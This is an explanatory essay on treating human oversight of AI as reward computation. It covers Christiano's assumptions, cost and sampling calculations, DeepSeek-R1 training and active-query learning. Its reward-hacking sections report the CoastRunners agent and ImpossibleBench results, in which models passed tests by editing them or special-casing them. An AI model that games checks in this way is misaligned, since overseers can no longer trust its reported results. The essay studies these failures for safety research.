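# Modelling human oversight of AI as reward computation

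## Reward functions, human overseers and the simplification in question

Much of the theory of AI safety models human oversight as reward computation. A person, the overseer, scores what an AI system has done or proposes to do, and training then makes high-scoring actions more likely. This approach comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rewards come from a short program that engineers write before training begins and that can score anything the agent does. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replaced this program with an overseer, acknowledged that this was a simplification, and argued that it "might not be a crazy simplification". How reasonable it is depends on what it leaves out and on what people want to conclude from it.

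### States, actions, rewards and returns

Mathewson (2024), in *The Reward Problem*, quotes Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, which defines reinforcement learning as "learning what to do so as to maximise a numerical reward signal". At each step the agent is in a state *s*, chooses an action *a*, receives a reward *r* and enters a new state. Knox gives two small examples in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. In a grid world the state is the cell the agent occupies and the actions are moves north, south, east or west. In a board game the state is the position on the board and an action is any legal move. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each state, and training consists of adjusting it.

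A good policy collects a lot of reward over time, which may mean giving some up on the next step. The total it collects is the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and so on. The discount γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now adds 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to the return. With γ = 0.99, it adds about 0.90.

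The world and the policy may both be unpredictable, so an agent aims to maximise the expected return. The value of an action, Q(*s*, *a*), is the expected return if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy.

Reward and value are easy to confuse. A chess player who sacrifices a queen and wins ten moves later earns no reward when making the sacrifice, because the game is not over, but the sacrifice still has a high Q. In games like this, almost every move earns zero reward, and the agent mostly has to learn which unrewarded moves lead to a win.

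The agent receives its reward from outside. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) describes the agent's goal as external to it, something the agent directs its actions towards and cannot change. The reward hypothesis is a separate assumption that a single stream of numbers can express any goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) set out to specify the conditions a set of goals must meet for the hypothesis to hold.

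### Where the numbers usually come from

Christiano's example of an ordinary reward function is "1 for a win, 0 for a draw, -1 for a loss". A computer can evaluate it almost instantly, as often as training requires, without anyone looking at the games. This is a fast reward function, meaning a program, fixed in advance, that takes little compute and returns a reward for any action or outcome.

Even in games, specifying a reward takes some human work. Mathewson recounts that the program that mastered Go received zero on every step until the end, then +1 or -1. But rule sets for Go differ in rare cases about who has won, and the engineers had to adopt one that gives a computable score for any finished position. For the video game Dota, OpenAI's researchers used a weighted sum of many game signals, with weights chosen by Dota experts on the project. When they tried rewarding only wins and losses,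 training was about ten times slower. Sony's researchers, training an agent to race cars in Gran Turismo, first rewarded progress around the track. The agent learned to stay behind a fast opponent, since that earned plenty of reward without the risk of a crash, so the researchers added a reward for overtaking.

The Sony team could repair its reward by watching what the agent did and changing the program. This gets harder as the number of requirements grows. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent that must reach a goal while limiting three other behaviours, such as standing in lava. Each behaviour adds a weighted term to the reward, and the designer must find weights that keep the agent within the limits without harming its performance on the main task. It argues that tuning these weights by hand does not scale to more complex problems.

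Outside games, designers often have no score to start from. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) uses driving as an example. Nobody has a perfect definition of good driving, but everyone agrees that hitting things is bad, so designers reward a car for avoiding accidents, which they can measure. This measure is called a proxy, and it is incomplete, since a car that never left the garage would satisfy it perfectly. What people want from a general assistant is even harder for a program to measure. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes the goal as agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, but those intentions are mostly unwritten. People may recognise good work when they see it without being able to write down the criteria they used.

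### Reward engineering

Daniel Dewey gave the task of designing rewards that reflect what people want its usual name, reward engineering. His paper "Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle" appears in *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*, the papers of a 2014 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Dewey's principle is that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the desired behaviour becomes more important and more difficult.

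Christiano took up the term in a January 2016 note published on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles. He expected that AI systems would have to optimise objectives that people define only implicitly or through expensive feedback, and that reinforcement learning would then need complex proxies for that feedback. He was concerned with the content of the reward, meaning which numbers would lead an agent that maximises them to do what its users want. The 2024 chapter with the lava uses the term more narrowly, for the tuning of weights alone. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) uses it for any way of designing a reward function, including with other algorithms, and keeps "reward shaping" for supplementary rewards that make a task easier to learn.

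Reward function design remains an open problem. Steven Byrnes's December 2025 essay *We need a field of reward function design* calls for a research field devoted to it.

### What Christiano assumed

In his first full post on the problem, dated 30 May 2016, Christiano imagined training one agent with the help of a second, "smarter" agent that made good decisions, and he let the evaluator consult this second agent any number of times. He conceded that such an evaluation might take too many resources to carry out. A few weeks later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which Christiano co-authored, described the same difficulty in more practical terms. Designers may have a sound way to evaluate behaviour, such as asking a human about a given situation, but be unable to use it often. The paper's example is an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray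 candy wrappers but put stray phones aside. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything would be a good check on the robot, but it can't ask them constantly.

*Thoughts on reward engineering* appeared on Christiano's blog, and he republished it in January 2019 to open the fifth part of a series on iterated amplification. This is his proposal for training AI systems under the oversight of people who are helped by earlier versions of the system. The essay uses a simple setup to cover what he calls the straightforward parts of reward engineering, and deliberately leaves aside the parts that seemed hardest to him.

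The agent takes a single action *a*. Christiano's reason for this simplification is that every difficulty of the one-action case also arises when an agent acts many times in a row, and the longer case adds complications of its own. With one action there is only one reward, so no later rewards can make up for anything it misses. Under the definitions above, the return is that reward, and the value of the action is the expected reward for taking it.

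An overseer specifies the reward R(a). Christiano says the overseer can be thought of as the user or, more realistically, as a team of engineers and researchers trying to express the user's preferences. He often writes as if the overseer computed R(a) personally for each particular action. He notes that this differs from normal practice, where the overseer writes a fast function once and is not involved after that. He justifies the simplification by saying that computing the reward for a particular action is "strictly easier than producing a fast general implementation", and he leaves the rest of the justification to section 6.

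Christiano also lets the overseer wait to score an action until the agent has carried it out, so that the overseer can use the action's short-term consequences to judge what will happen later.

Section 6 is about rewards that take much more computation than running the agent. Christiano argues that a reward function capturing everything people care about would be very complicated, and more so if it also had to forecast the consequences of actions. He would rather keep this function as the true objective than replace it with a simple proxy, which he would give the agent only as a hint to speed up early learning. To make this practical, he relies on semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees the reward for only some of its actions. If that works, a human overseer could compute rewards for a fast agent "on a case by case basis", and nobody would have to design the fast proxy.

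The expensive reward will never capture human preferences perfectly, but he also suggests that it may be just as good as a perfect one if, whenever two outcomes have the same expected reward, the agent cannot predict which of them people would prefer.

The defence is modestly worded: case-by-case scoring "might" be possible and the simplification "might" not be crazy. It is also narrow, because section 6 mostly answers the objection that scoring would take too many resources. A reader who accepts the whole defence agrees that an overseer would have the resources to give the scores, but can still doubt whether the scores would be any good.

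### A clinic that answers letters

Suppose a clinic trains an agent to reply to letters from patients. The state is the patient's letter and any records the agent may see, and the action is the text of the reply.

The clinic could reward the agent using a rule that gives 1 if the patient sends no follow-up letter within a week and 0 otherwise. The reward arrives late, but the same few lines of code can compute it for every reply the agent writes. Alternatively, the clinic could ask a nurse to read each letter and reply, then score the reply from 0 to 1. The rule is a fast reward function, and the nurse is an overseer who scores case by case.

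Suppose a mother writes that her son has had a fever for four days and asks whether she should wait. One possible reply tells her that most fevers pass and that she need not write again. She takes the boy to hospital two days later and the clinic hears nothing more from her, so the rule returns a 1. The nurse gives the reply 0.1 because it never asked about a rash or a stiff neck. Another possible reply asks about both and tells the mother to take him to hospital at once if he has either, and otherwise to write back the next day. She writes back, so the rule returns a 0, but the nurse gives the reply 0.9.

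The nurse does better here because she can judge the letter using everything she knows, including things nobody thought to put in a rule. But she is slow, sees only what is on the page, and might have given the same letter 0.7 on another day.

### Seven claims

Treating her as a source of rewards, and drawing conclusions about human oversight from the result, takes more than section 6 supplies. It takes seven claims, which Christiano does not list in this form:

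1. Working out the score of one action is easier than writing a function that scores all of them.
2. A few scores are enough to train an agent that acts far more often than anyone can check.
3. The score of a single action can cover that action's later effects.
4. People's judgements behave like numbers from a stable function.
5. The overseer knows enough to judge the action.
6. The agent cannot influence how the overseer arrives at the score.
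7. Scoring actions captures what matters in human oversight.

Christiano does not endorse all seven claims equally. He states flatly that one action is easier to score than all actions, and he hopes that semi-supervised learning will make a few scores sufficient. He sees no real alternative to a score that includes the overseer's forecast of an action's later effects. He treats stable judgement as a difficulty to work around, since he thinks a human judge has no hope of being consistent across the board. In an appendix on harder problems, he discusses what the overseer knows under the heading of informed oversight, which means giving the overseer the information about an action that the agent had. He also discusses agents that exploit flaws in the reward there. He never argues for the last claim, which comes with the decision to describe oversight as reward computation.

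Claims 1 and 2 concern tractability, or whether people can analyse the overseer model and run it with the resources they have. If they are false, the clinic's nurse is only a thought experiment and the clinic will end up using the rule. Claims 3 to 7 concern fidelity, or whether the model keeps the features of real oversight that affect the conclusion someone draws from it. Fidelity therefore depends on the question the model is used to answer. Treating a nurse as a noisy source of numbers may be harmless when estimating how many letters she must read before the agent writes decent replies, but it could invalidate an argument that the agent will not learn to write replies that merely look good to nurses.

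## Is judging one action easier than writing a rule for all actions?

Christiano's case for scoring actions one at a time starts from the fact that anyone who has a fast program for R can run it on an action *a* to get R(a). But someone who can score a single action may not be able to write that program. The clinic's nurse can see that a reply to the mother of a feverish boy should have asked about a rash, but she would struggle to write a program that finds the missing question in every reply.

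Taken alone, the argument proves only that judging one action is no harder than writing the rule. For some rewards the two jobs are nearly the same. Someone who can reliably check an agent's answer to 7,919 × 6,841 already knows how to multiply, and the procedure is quick to code. Judging is easier than writing the rule when people rely on knowledge they can't turn into rules. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, give driving through a busy city and holding a conversation as examples. People judge these with concepts like safety and enjoyment, and designing a reward by hand may be impractical for an agent that lacks those concepts. Krueger and colleagues also point out that a person who scores actions as they occur has to deal only with the ones the agent actually takes, while a rule has to cover all the others too.

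### The same target and the same accuracy

Christiano's argument compares two ways of computing the same R. In practice, people who write a fast function often write one that computes something else. Writing the clinic's follow-up rule takes less effort than reading one letter carefully, but the rule measures whether the patient wrote back, while the nurse judges whether the reply was good. The example therefore doesn't refute Christiano. Still, the clinic has to choose between the nurse's judgement and an easily written proxy, because no program that reproduces that judgement is available.

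Judging one action is no harder than writing a rule only if the two scores are also equally accurate. Suppose an agent writes a 300-line program for sorting lists. A programmer who reads it may not notice that it crashes on an empty list, while a test that runs it on an empty list will catch the fault every time. To be as reliable as a few hundred such tests, the programmer would have to trace the code by hand on the same few hundred inputs, which takes much longer than writing the tests. The overseer could write the tests and run them once. Judging the program would then be no harder than writing a rule, but only because the overseer would have written a rule to judge it.

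### What the comparison leaves out

Judging one action may be easier than writing a rule for all actions, but training requires many judgments. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a language model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero on problems in mathematics, programming and logic, using only rewards computed by code. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that training ran for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million scores. A person who spent one minute on each answer, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need 44 years to score them all, while the whole training run took about 198 hours.

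A program is also consistent without extra work. It gives the same answer the same score at step 1 and at step 10,000, whereas the nurse's scores vary from day to day. People can reduce this noise by averaging. If the errors are independent, averaging four judgements halves the typical error but takes four times the work. DeepSeek did this when it used a language model to compare answers to open-ended questions. It had the model judge each pair four times, randomly assigning which answer came first, and averaged the results.

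Finally, engineers can test a rule before training begins. Guo and colleagues describe doing this with the tests for 7,655 competition programming problems. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs that generated test cases. The researchers used solutions they knew to be correct to filter out invalid tests, then selected tests that exposed the flaws in solutions they knew to be wrong. A clinic could similarly test a nurse's judgment on practice letters, but she couldn't review a million of them in an afternoon.

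Such trials find only the faults that somebody thought to look for. Sony's engineers thought of rewarding overtaking only after watching their agent race. An overseer who scores case by case can react to an unforeseen trick the first time it turns up, if she recognises it.

### When a rule pays for itself

The number of scores can be put into a simple calculation. Let B be the cost of writing the rule, f the cost of running it once and h the cost of one human score. For N scores, the rule costs B + fN and the overseer costs hN. The two are equal when

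N = B/(h − f)

With B = $50,000, h = $2 and f close to zero, N is 25,000, and the rule is cheaper than the overseer above that number. DeepSeek's run used 5.3 million scores, about 200 times as many. At $2 each, human scores would have cost $10.6 million, while Guo and colleagues put the computing cost of the run at $202,000. Human scoring would have had to cost less than four cents an answer to stay below that computing cost.

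All three costs can change. Running a rule can be slow when it requires executing code, and DeepSeek had to run its reward programs at the same time as other stages of training to avoid waiting for them. Evaluations of software engineering tasks took so long that the company made little use of large-scale reinforcement learning for those tasks. In the example, raising f to $1.50 moves the break-even point from 25,000 scores to 100,000, and at $2 the rule never pays for itself.

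B is rarely a one-time effort either. Games engineers adjust their rewards after writing them, and a new task may need a new rule. Mathewson argues that reinforcement learning won't work in the real world if every new environment needs its own reward function first. DeepSeek's mathematics reward avoids some of this work because one short program compares any answer with a reference answer. Somebody still had to collect the reference answers, which for the later model DeepSeek-R1 covered 26,000 problems. But each reference answer can be used to check many attempts, and the model made 16 every time a problem came up.

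AI is making some rules easier to write. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) evaluated three coding agents by deleting all the human-written tests from software projects and having the agents replace them. The agents produced tests of similar quality at very different costs. Claude Code needed roughly five times as many tests as Codex to cover a comparable amount of the code. All three also wrote some vacuous tests, which check nothing useful, at rates that were lowest in Python and highest in Rust. A team that wants to use such tests as a reward has to include the work of weeding these out in B. AI also lowers h, since it can help with judging.

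The formula assumes the rule's scores are as good as the overseer's. If the rule's extra mistakes cause a loss L, the break-even point becomes (B + L)/(h − f). Suppose the clinic expects bad advice from an agent trained on its follow-up rule to cost $1 million more than bad advice from an agent trained on the nurse's scores. With the other numbers unchanged, the rule breaks even at 525,000 scores instead of 25,000. L is much harder to estimate than B, and for a loose proxy it may be far larger.

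### Rewards that a program can check

For DeepSeek's problems, L was small enough for coded rewards to work very well. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. The accuracy part compared the model's final answer to a mathematics problem with the reference answer, or ran the model's program on test cases. The format part checked that the model had put its reasoning between the required markers. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the human competitors' average.

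Guo and colleagues give two reasons for not using a reward model, a neural network that predicts scores, on these problems. They had observed that reward models are vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, in which the agent scores highly without doing what the designers wanted. Retraining the reward model to fix this also takes a lot of computing power and complicates the whole process.

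They also tried rewarding individual steps of reasoning, and list this among their unsuccessful attempts. It was hard to define a step, and hard to tell whether a step was correct because automatic labels could be poor and human labelling didn't scale. A network that scored the steps would also be open to reward hacking again. The method did help to rank finished answers, but in their experiments the benefit didn't justify the extra computation.

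This result seems to conflict with claim 1, because judging one small action, a step in an argument, was harder than writing a rule that marks every final answer. This happened because the two tasks had different targets. A step can be sound in an attempt that fails, and a wrong step can come before a correct answer if the model later fixes it. DeepSeek did well by choosing a target that a program could compute, and the "strictly easier" argument doesn't address that choice.

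The range of such targets has grown. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training data because their correctness was hard to determine. A proof assistant removes this difficulty for any proof written in its formal language. The best known, Lean, dates from 2013. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how it reduces the need for mathematicians to check one another's work repeatedly by hand. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, accepts or rejects each proof, and that verdict can serve as a reward of 1 or 0. Building Lean took years, but anyone who trains an agent now can use it without repeating that work. Checking a long proof by hand can take an expert weeks. B is therefore low and h is very high, so the rule takes less total effort than human judgment after a handful of proofs.

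Proofs also cover more than tests, which check only the inputs somebody chose. In the slides *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), the system's chief architect reports that a general-purpose AI translated the compression library zlib into Lean, passed its test suite and then proved the code correct for every possible input. But Lean can't check whether the theorem expresses everything people wanted. For example, a proof that decompression always restores the original file would still be valid if the code took an hour to do it.

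### How agents exploit coded rewards

An early and famous failure came in 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained an agent to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles to hit them, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, yet it scored higher on average than human players. Its designers had used points as a stand-in for racing well because they were easy to program, but the agent could earn them without racing well.

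Language models have more opportunity to do this because they can often edit or inspect the code that checks their work. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often they do it by taking programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changing the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task, the correct answer to an example was 2, but the altered test required 3. The researchers told the models to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so a model could pass only by cheating.

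OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases on repairs to real software projects, with one expected test value altered per task, and in 2.9% on short, self-contained programming puzzles. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or that counted how often the test had called a function and changed the output accordingly. Some returned an object defined to be equal to whatever the test compared it with.

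These percentages come from tasks that no model could pass honestly, so they don't show how often models cheat on ordinary work. Zhong and colleagues studied finished models and didn't train any on the faulty tests. But if the tests had been used as the reward, each of these passes would have earned the maximum, and training would have made the cheating more likely.

Better engineering reduced cheating considerably. On puzzles whose tests contradicted each other, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's cheating from 92% to 1%. Hiding the tests brought cheating on the software repairs close to zero, though the models then did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided that loss and stopped the models from editing them, but they could still cheat in other ways. When models could stop and flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate on software repairs with contradictory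 tests fell from 54% to 9%. This option reduced cheating much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

A reader who checks each piece of code instead of trusting the tests can also miss cheating. When Zhong and colleagues used language models as the readers, the models caught 86–89% of the cheating on the puzzles but only 42–65% on the software repairs. A human expert might do better, but the argument still needs the condition of equal accuracy, because without it we would be comparing a flawed rule with a flawless judge.

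Coded rewards can also go wrong by leaving something out, even when the model isn't exploiting a loophole. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to solve problems, but it mixed languages in its reasoning. This made the reasoning hard to read, and its reward didn't penalize it. For DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the target language. In a test on a smaller model, this kept the language consistent and slightly reduced performance on programming. As with Sony's racing agent, the engineers could write the missing rule once they had seen the problem, because it depended on something a program could count.

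### Tasks without a checker

Many tasks have no such count. The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* reports that AI has improved more in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the result, than in writing or consulting. Coded rewards probably explain part of the difference. The article cites the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who argues that reinforcement learning is efficient only when feedback is automatic.

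Results from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR are consistent with this. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. It is unclear how far progress on checkable tasks carries over to work that is harder to score. These results also do not prove that missing rewards cause the shortfall, since open-ended tasks may be harder to learn for other reasons.

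Claim 1 is most useful for these tasks, because people can often judge an essay that they couldn't write a program to mark. DeepSeek's practice supports this: for writing and other general questions, it trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers instead of using rules. The company found that longer training against this kind of reward could lead to hacking, where the reward rose while the model's results in programming contests fell. It therefore used the reward model only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage.

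Even 400 steps, at 512 answers each, produce about 205,000 answers. Having people score them at $2 each would have cost about $410,000, more than the $294,000 that Guo and colleagues give as the computing cost of the whole project.

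## Can a few slow human judgements train a fast agent?

If people had scored only one in a hundred of the 205,000 answers from those last 400 steps, DeepSeek would have paid them about $4,100. Claim 2 is that scoring such a small share can be enough to train the agent. Christiano's defence of the simplification depends on this claim. If it is false, case-by-case human scoring is practical only when the agent acts about as slowly as people do.

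An agent might learn directly from the few actions that people score. Or a reward model could learn to predict those scores and then supply rewards for the actions people haven't scored.

### Scoring a random sample

In semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the agent's goal is still to maximise the total reward over all its actions, including those whose reward it never sees. A reply the nurse never reads therefore counts as much as one she scores.

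Christiano's version appears in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*. Whenever the system needs feedback on an action, it flips a biased coin, which in his example comes up heads 0.001% of the time. It consults a human only if the coin comes up heads, and the human may answer long after the system has acted. Whatever the result, the system decides what to do by predicting what the human would say if the coin came up heads.

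At this rate an agent that answered a million letters would send about ten to the nurse, who could spend an hour on each. The extra time should reduce her errors, and a committee could take her place. Arbital argues against lowering the rate to zero because the human has to stay in practice and the system needs examples to predict from. A system that understands people poorly may need to consult them regularly, although many copies can share the answers.

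The coin also makes the scored actions a fair sample of everything the agent does, provided the agent can't tell which actions the overseer will score. The agent then can't behave well on the scored actions and badly on the rest. Christiano regards this as a formal guarantee that the training data does not differ noticeably from the cases the agent meets in use. He expects a less demanding method to be enough for most practical purposes, and values this one mainly as a way of checking whether human supervision could still work for very powerful systems. The guarantee covers only average behaviour, so an agent that does well on average can still occasionally make a terrible mistake.

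### What the overseer adds to the bill

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, asked Christiano why such a costly overseer wouldn't make his approach uncompetitive, since developers who used a cheaper reward might get a better agent for the same money. Christiano replied that the cost is acceptable if the overseer scores rarely enough. An overseer that costs 10 times as much to run as the policy has to run less than a tenth as often as the policy does.

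Suppose running the policy once costs 1, one score costs k, and the overseer scores a share q of the actions. The cost per action is then

1 + kq

With k = 10, scoring every action makes training 11 times as expensive, scoring a tenth of them doubles the cost, and scoring one in 1,000 adds 1%. Human judgements usually cost more than that. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training cost a little under four cents per answer, so a $2 human score would have cost about 50 times as much. Scoring one in 100 of its 5.3 million answers would have added about $106,000, or half the computing bill. Scoring one in 1,000 would have added $10,600, or 5%.

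These calculations show only that collecting a sample of human judgements is feasible. Dai then asked whether Christiano expected semi-supervised reinforcement learning to compete with the ordinary kind, and why he wanted reinforcement learning at all. If the overseer can already perform at the level the agent should reach, the agent could learn to copy it instead. Christiano thought that copying alone probably wouldn't be competitive, and that even a tenfold slowdown could be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning.

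Dai also raised a problem that the formula leaves out. An agent trained on a simple reward might learn it accurately and compare many possible actions against it, whereas an agent trained on an overseer's complicated judgement would have to use much of its capacity to model the overseer and would have less left for finding good actions. This worry is reasonable, but it applies to any reward as complicated as human judgement, however little computation the reward takes. The problem comes from wanting good replies instead of few follow-up letters, and sampling neither causes nor removes it.

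### Faults that the sample misses

Suppose the nurse scores one reply in 1,000, and 1% of the replies give an adult dose for a child. The chance that a given reply has this fault and reaches the nurse is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000. On average she will first see the fault after about 100,000 replies, by which time the agent will have sent about 1,000 wrong doses. There is a 5% chance that it takes more than 300,000 replies.

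The figure of 1,000 doesn't depend on how common the fault is. Each faulty reply has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the nurse, so it takes 1,000 of them on average for one to reach her. If the fault occurs in one reply in a million, this takes a billion replies, but the number of wrong doses is the same. If one fault does harm H, the expected harm up to the first sighting is H/q. This is $5,000 for a fault that wastes $5 of a patient's time, and 1,000 deaths for a fault that kills. If a disaster can happen only once, there is a 99.9% chance that the nurse doesn't score the action that causes it, and if she does, her score may come too late.

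Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small group of the agent's decisions matters much, so serious harm can only build up over many of them. The short note *low vs high stakes alignment* describes the condition more formally. Developers keep retraining and redeploying the agent, and each new version can learn from all data older than some delay, perhaps one to three months. The stakes are the most harm that a single bad action could do if the agent behaved as intended from then on.

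Slow retraining can do more damage than checking only a sample of replies. If the clinic sends 10,000 replies a day and needs 30 days to retrain its agent, a fault that affects 1% of replies will spoil 3,000 after the nurse has spotted it, in addition to the 1,000 it spoiled before. The stakes are low only if the clinic can tolerate all 4,000 bad replies.

Even then the situation may not be safe. Christiano imagines a world whose safeguards allow big changes only in tiny pieces over thousands of days. An AI system could still do great harm there if people didn't understand the pieces. If an overseer would approve every piece, scoring more of them wouldn't help.

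Christiano suggests oversampling high-stakes decisions during training and scaling their rewards down by the same factor, which keeps their contribution to the total correct. For example, the clinic might send the nurse every letter that mentions chest pain. But Shah (2019) points out in *Alignment Newsletter #43* that oversampling high-stakes decisions is hard without knowing what they might be.

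Developers can also look for disasters before deployment. Shah describes a version in which an oracle can label any sequence of observations and actions as catastrophic or not. With unlimited computing power, developers could search every possible situation, train the agent to avoid each catastrophe they found, and repeat until none was left. A real search will probably miss some, and the agent need only encounter one of those for a disaster to happen. Christiano wrote that he didn't think anybody really knew how to cope with rare high-stakes decisions. So a few scores may be enough to make an agent good at its ordinary work, but they can't show that it will never do something disastrous.

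### How much a few scores can teach

Shah also worries that, even for ordinary work, there "isn't enough information in just a few evaluations" to pin down the true reward. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information. How many judgements an agent needs depends heavily on what it can assume before it sees any. If 30 yes-or-no features describe a reply, such as whether it asks about a rash, there are more than a billion kinds of reply. If the nurse's approval could depend on those features in any way, the agent would need her verdict on every kind. But if her score is a weighted sum of the features, 31 well-chosen exact scores determine all the weights.

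Arbital's partial answer is that someone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict an objection to any plan that involves dropping them, without having seen anybody object to a dropped box. A language model learns a lot of this kind of knowledge from human writing before anyone scores its work, so it starts much better off than an agent that learns only from scores. It may still be wrong about what its particular overseer wants.

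An agent can also learn from unscored actions, because it can observe what happens after them. *Generalized Linear Markov Decision Process* (2025) presents a method that uses all the data to estimate how the world responds to actions, but only the steps with a visible reward to estimate rewards. The method gives its reward estimate for an action a wider margin of uncertainty when few scored examples resemble that action.

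### Paying to see a reward

Krueger and his co-authors studied how often an agent should ask. In their active reinforcement learning, the agent earns a reward every time it acts but finds out what the reward was only if it pays a query cost c. In the simplest case it has a fixed set of options, each with an unknown average reward, and chooses one in each of n rounds. Krueger and colleagues measure its performance by expected regret:

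Regretₙ = E[ Σ (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ) ]

The sum runs over the n rounds. μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent asks to see that reward and 0 if not. The agent's loss therefore grows both when it chooses badly and when it asks to see a reward.

Worst-case regret over n rounds grows in proportion to n^(1/2) when the agent can see rewards without penalty, and to n^(2/3) when each query carries a penalty. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds is 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second. Even with the penalty, regret per round shrinks towards zero as n grows.

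A rough calculation explains the exponent. Suppose the agent pays for m observations and then sticks with the option that looks best. The observations cost cm. Its estimates are off by about 1/√m, and it may lose that much in every round, or n/√m altogether. The sum of the two is smallest when

m = (n/2c)^(2/3)

With c = 1 and a million rounds, m is about 6,300, or 0.6% of the rounds. With a billion rounds it is about 630,000, or 0.06%. The share of actions that needs a score shrinks as the agent acts more often, which is good theoretical support for claim 2.

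Krueger and colleagues show that in this setting the agent should ask for a while and then stop for good. If asking isn't worthwhile now, it will be worth even less in the next round, when the agent knows no more and has less time left to use the answer. The argument holds only if the options stay the same. The clinic gets different letters in the flu season, and its agent writes new kinds of replies as it learns. The nurse therefore has to keep judging replies, and in Christiano's scheme she does, because cases are still sent to her by coin flip.

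Deciding when to stop querying is also hard. One more observation seldom changes which option looks best, so an agent that values observations one at a time stops too early. Krueger and colleagues proposed a rule in which the agent estimates how many observations in a row it would take to change its mind, and queries only if their total cost is less than a set fraction of what it expects to lose by committing now. In simulations, the rule never quite beat the other methods, but it held up better when the query cost changed. When actions come in sequence, the agent can save queries by learning which states it can't avoid. Every game of chess starts from the same position, for example, so knowing that position's reward wouldn't help a player choose better moves.

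*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) applied similar ideas to language models. A person compares two answers only when the model is uncertain which one the person would prefer. Otherwise, the model trains on its own prediction. In theory, the number of comparisons grows roughly as d²/Δ², where d is the number of features that determine the reward and Δ is the smallest gap in reward between the best answer and any worse one. Halving this gap therefore quadruples the number of comparisons, but the formula doesn't include the number of answers the model generates. The result assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

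In practice the saving was much smaller. On a dataset of 62,000 comparisons, Ji and colleagues needed about half the human labels, rather than one in 1,000, to match the standard method. That still lowers the cost of labelling.

### Rewards that stay hidden

An active learner can always accept a penalty to see its reward, but a clinic's agent may work nights, when no nurse is on duty to give a judgement. A monitored Markov decision process covers such cases. It takes a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent's states, actions and rewards, and adds a monitor, a second process that shows the agent either its true reward or nothing. The agent may be able to influence the monitor, for example by switching on a sensor, and hidden rewards still count towards its total.

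*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows how a standard way of exploring can fail when the agent cannot always see its rewards. Many algorithms start with a high estimate for anything untried, try it, and lower the estimate if the reward is smaller. In one example, a corridor has a small coin near the agent's starting point and a large coin at the far end, and the agent sees what a coin is worth only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent expects both coins to be equally valuable, so it takes the nearer one and skips the button. It never sees a reward that would correct its estimate, so it keeps collecting the small coin. Parisi and colleagues instead had the agent keep returning to whatever it had tried least often, and proved that it eventually learns the best policy if every reward can be seen in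 some circumstances.

The first result on how long this takes came from Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*. Logarithmic factors aside, the number of steps on which their algorithm may still fall noticeably short is at most proportional to

|S||A|H / (ε³(1 − γ)⁵ρ)

Here |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, H is the maximum length of an episode (one complete run of the task), ε is the shortfall the designers will tolerate and γ is the discount. The new term is ρ, the smallest non-zero chance of seeing a reward. If ρ falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the bound becomes 100 times as large. The agent then sees rewards a hundredth as often but trains for 100 times as long, so it sees about the same number of them. In this setting, scoring a smaller share of the actions makes training longer without saving the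 overseer any work. Kazemipour and colleagues also prove, for a simpler problem, that no algorithm can substantially improve on this dependence on ρ.

This is consistent with the calculation in which the share of scored actions shrank. An agent needs a certain number of scores to learn a task to a given accuracy, whatever share of its actions the overseer scores. Once it has learned a task that doesn't change, it can keep acting without more scores.

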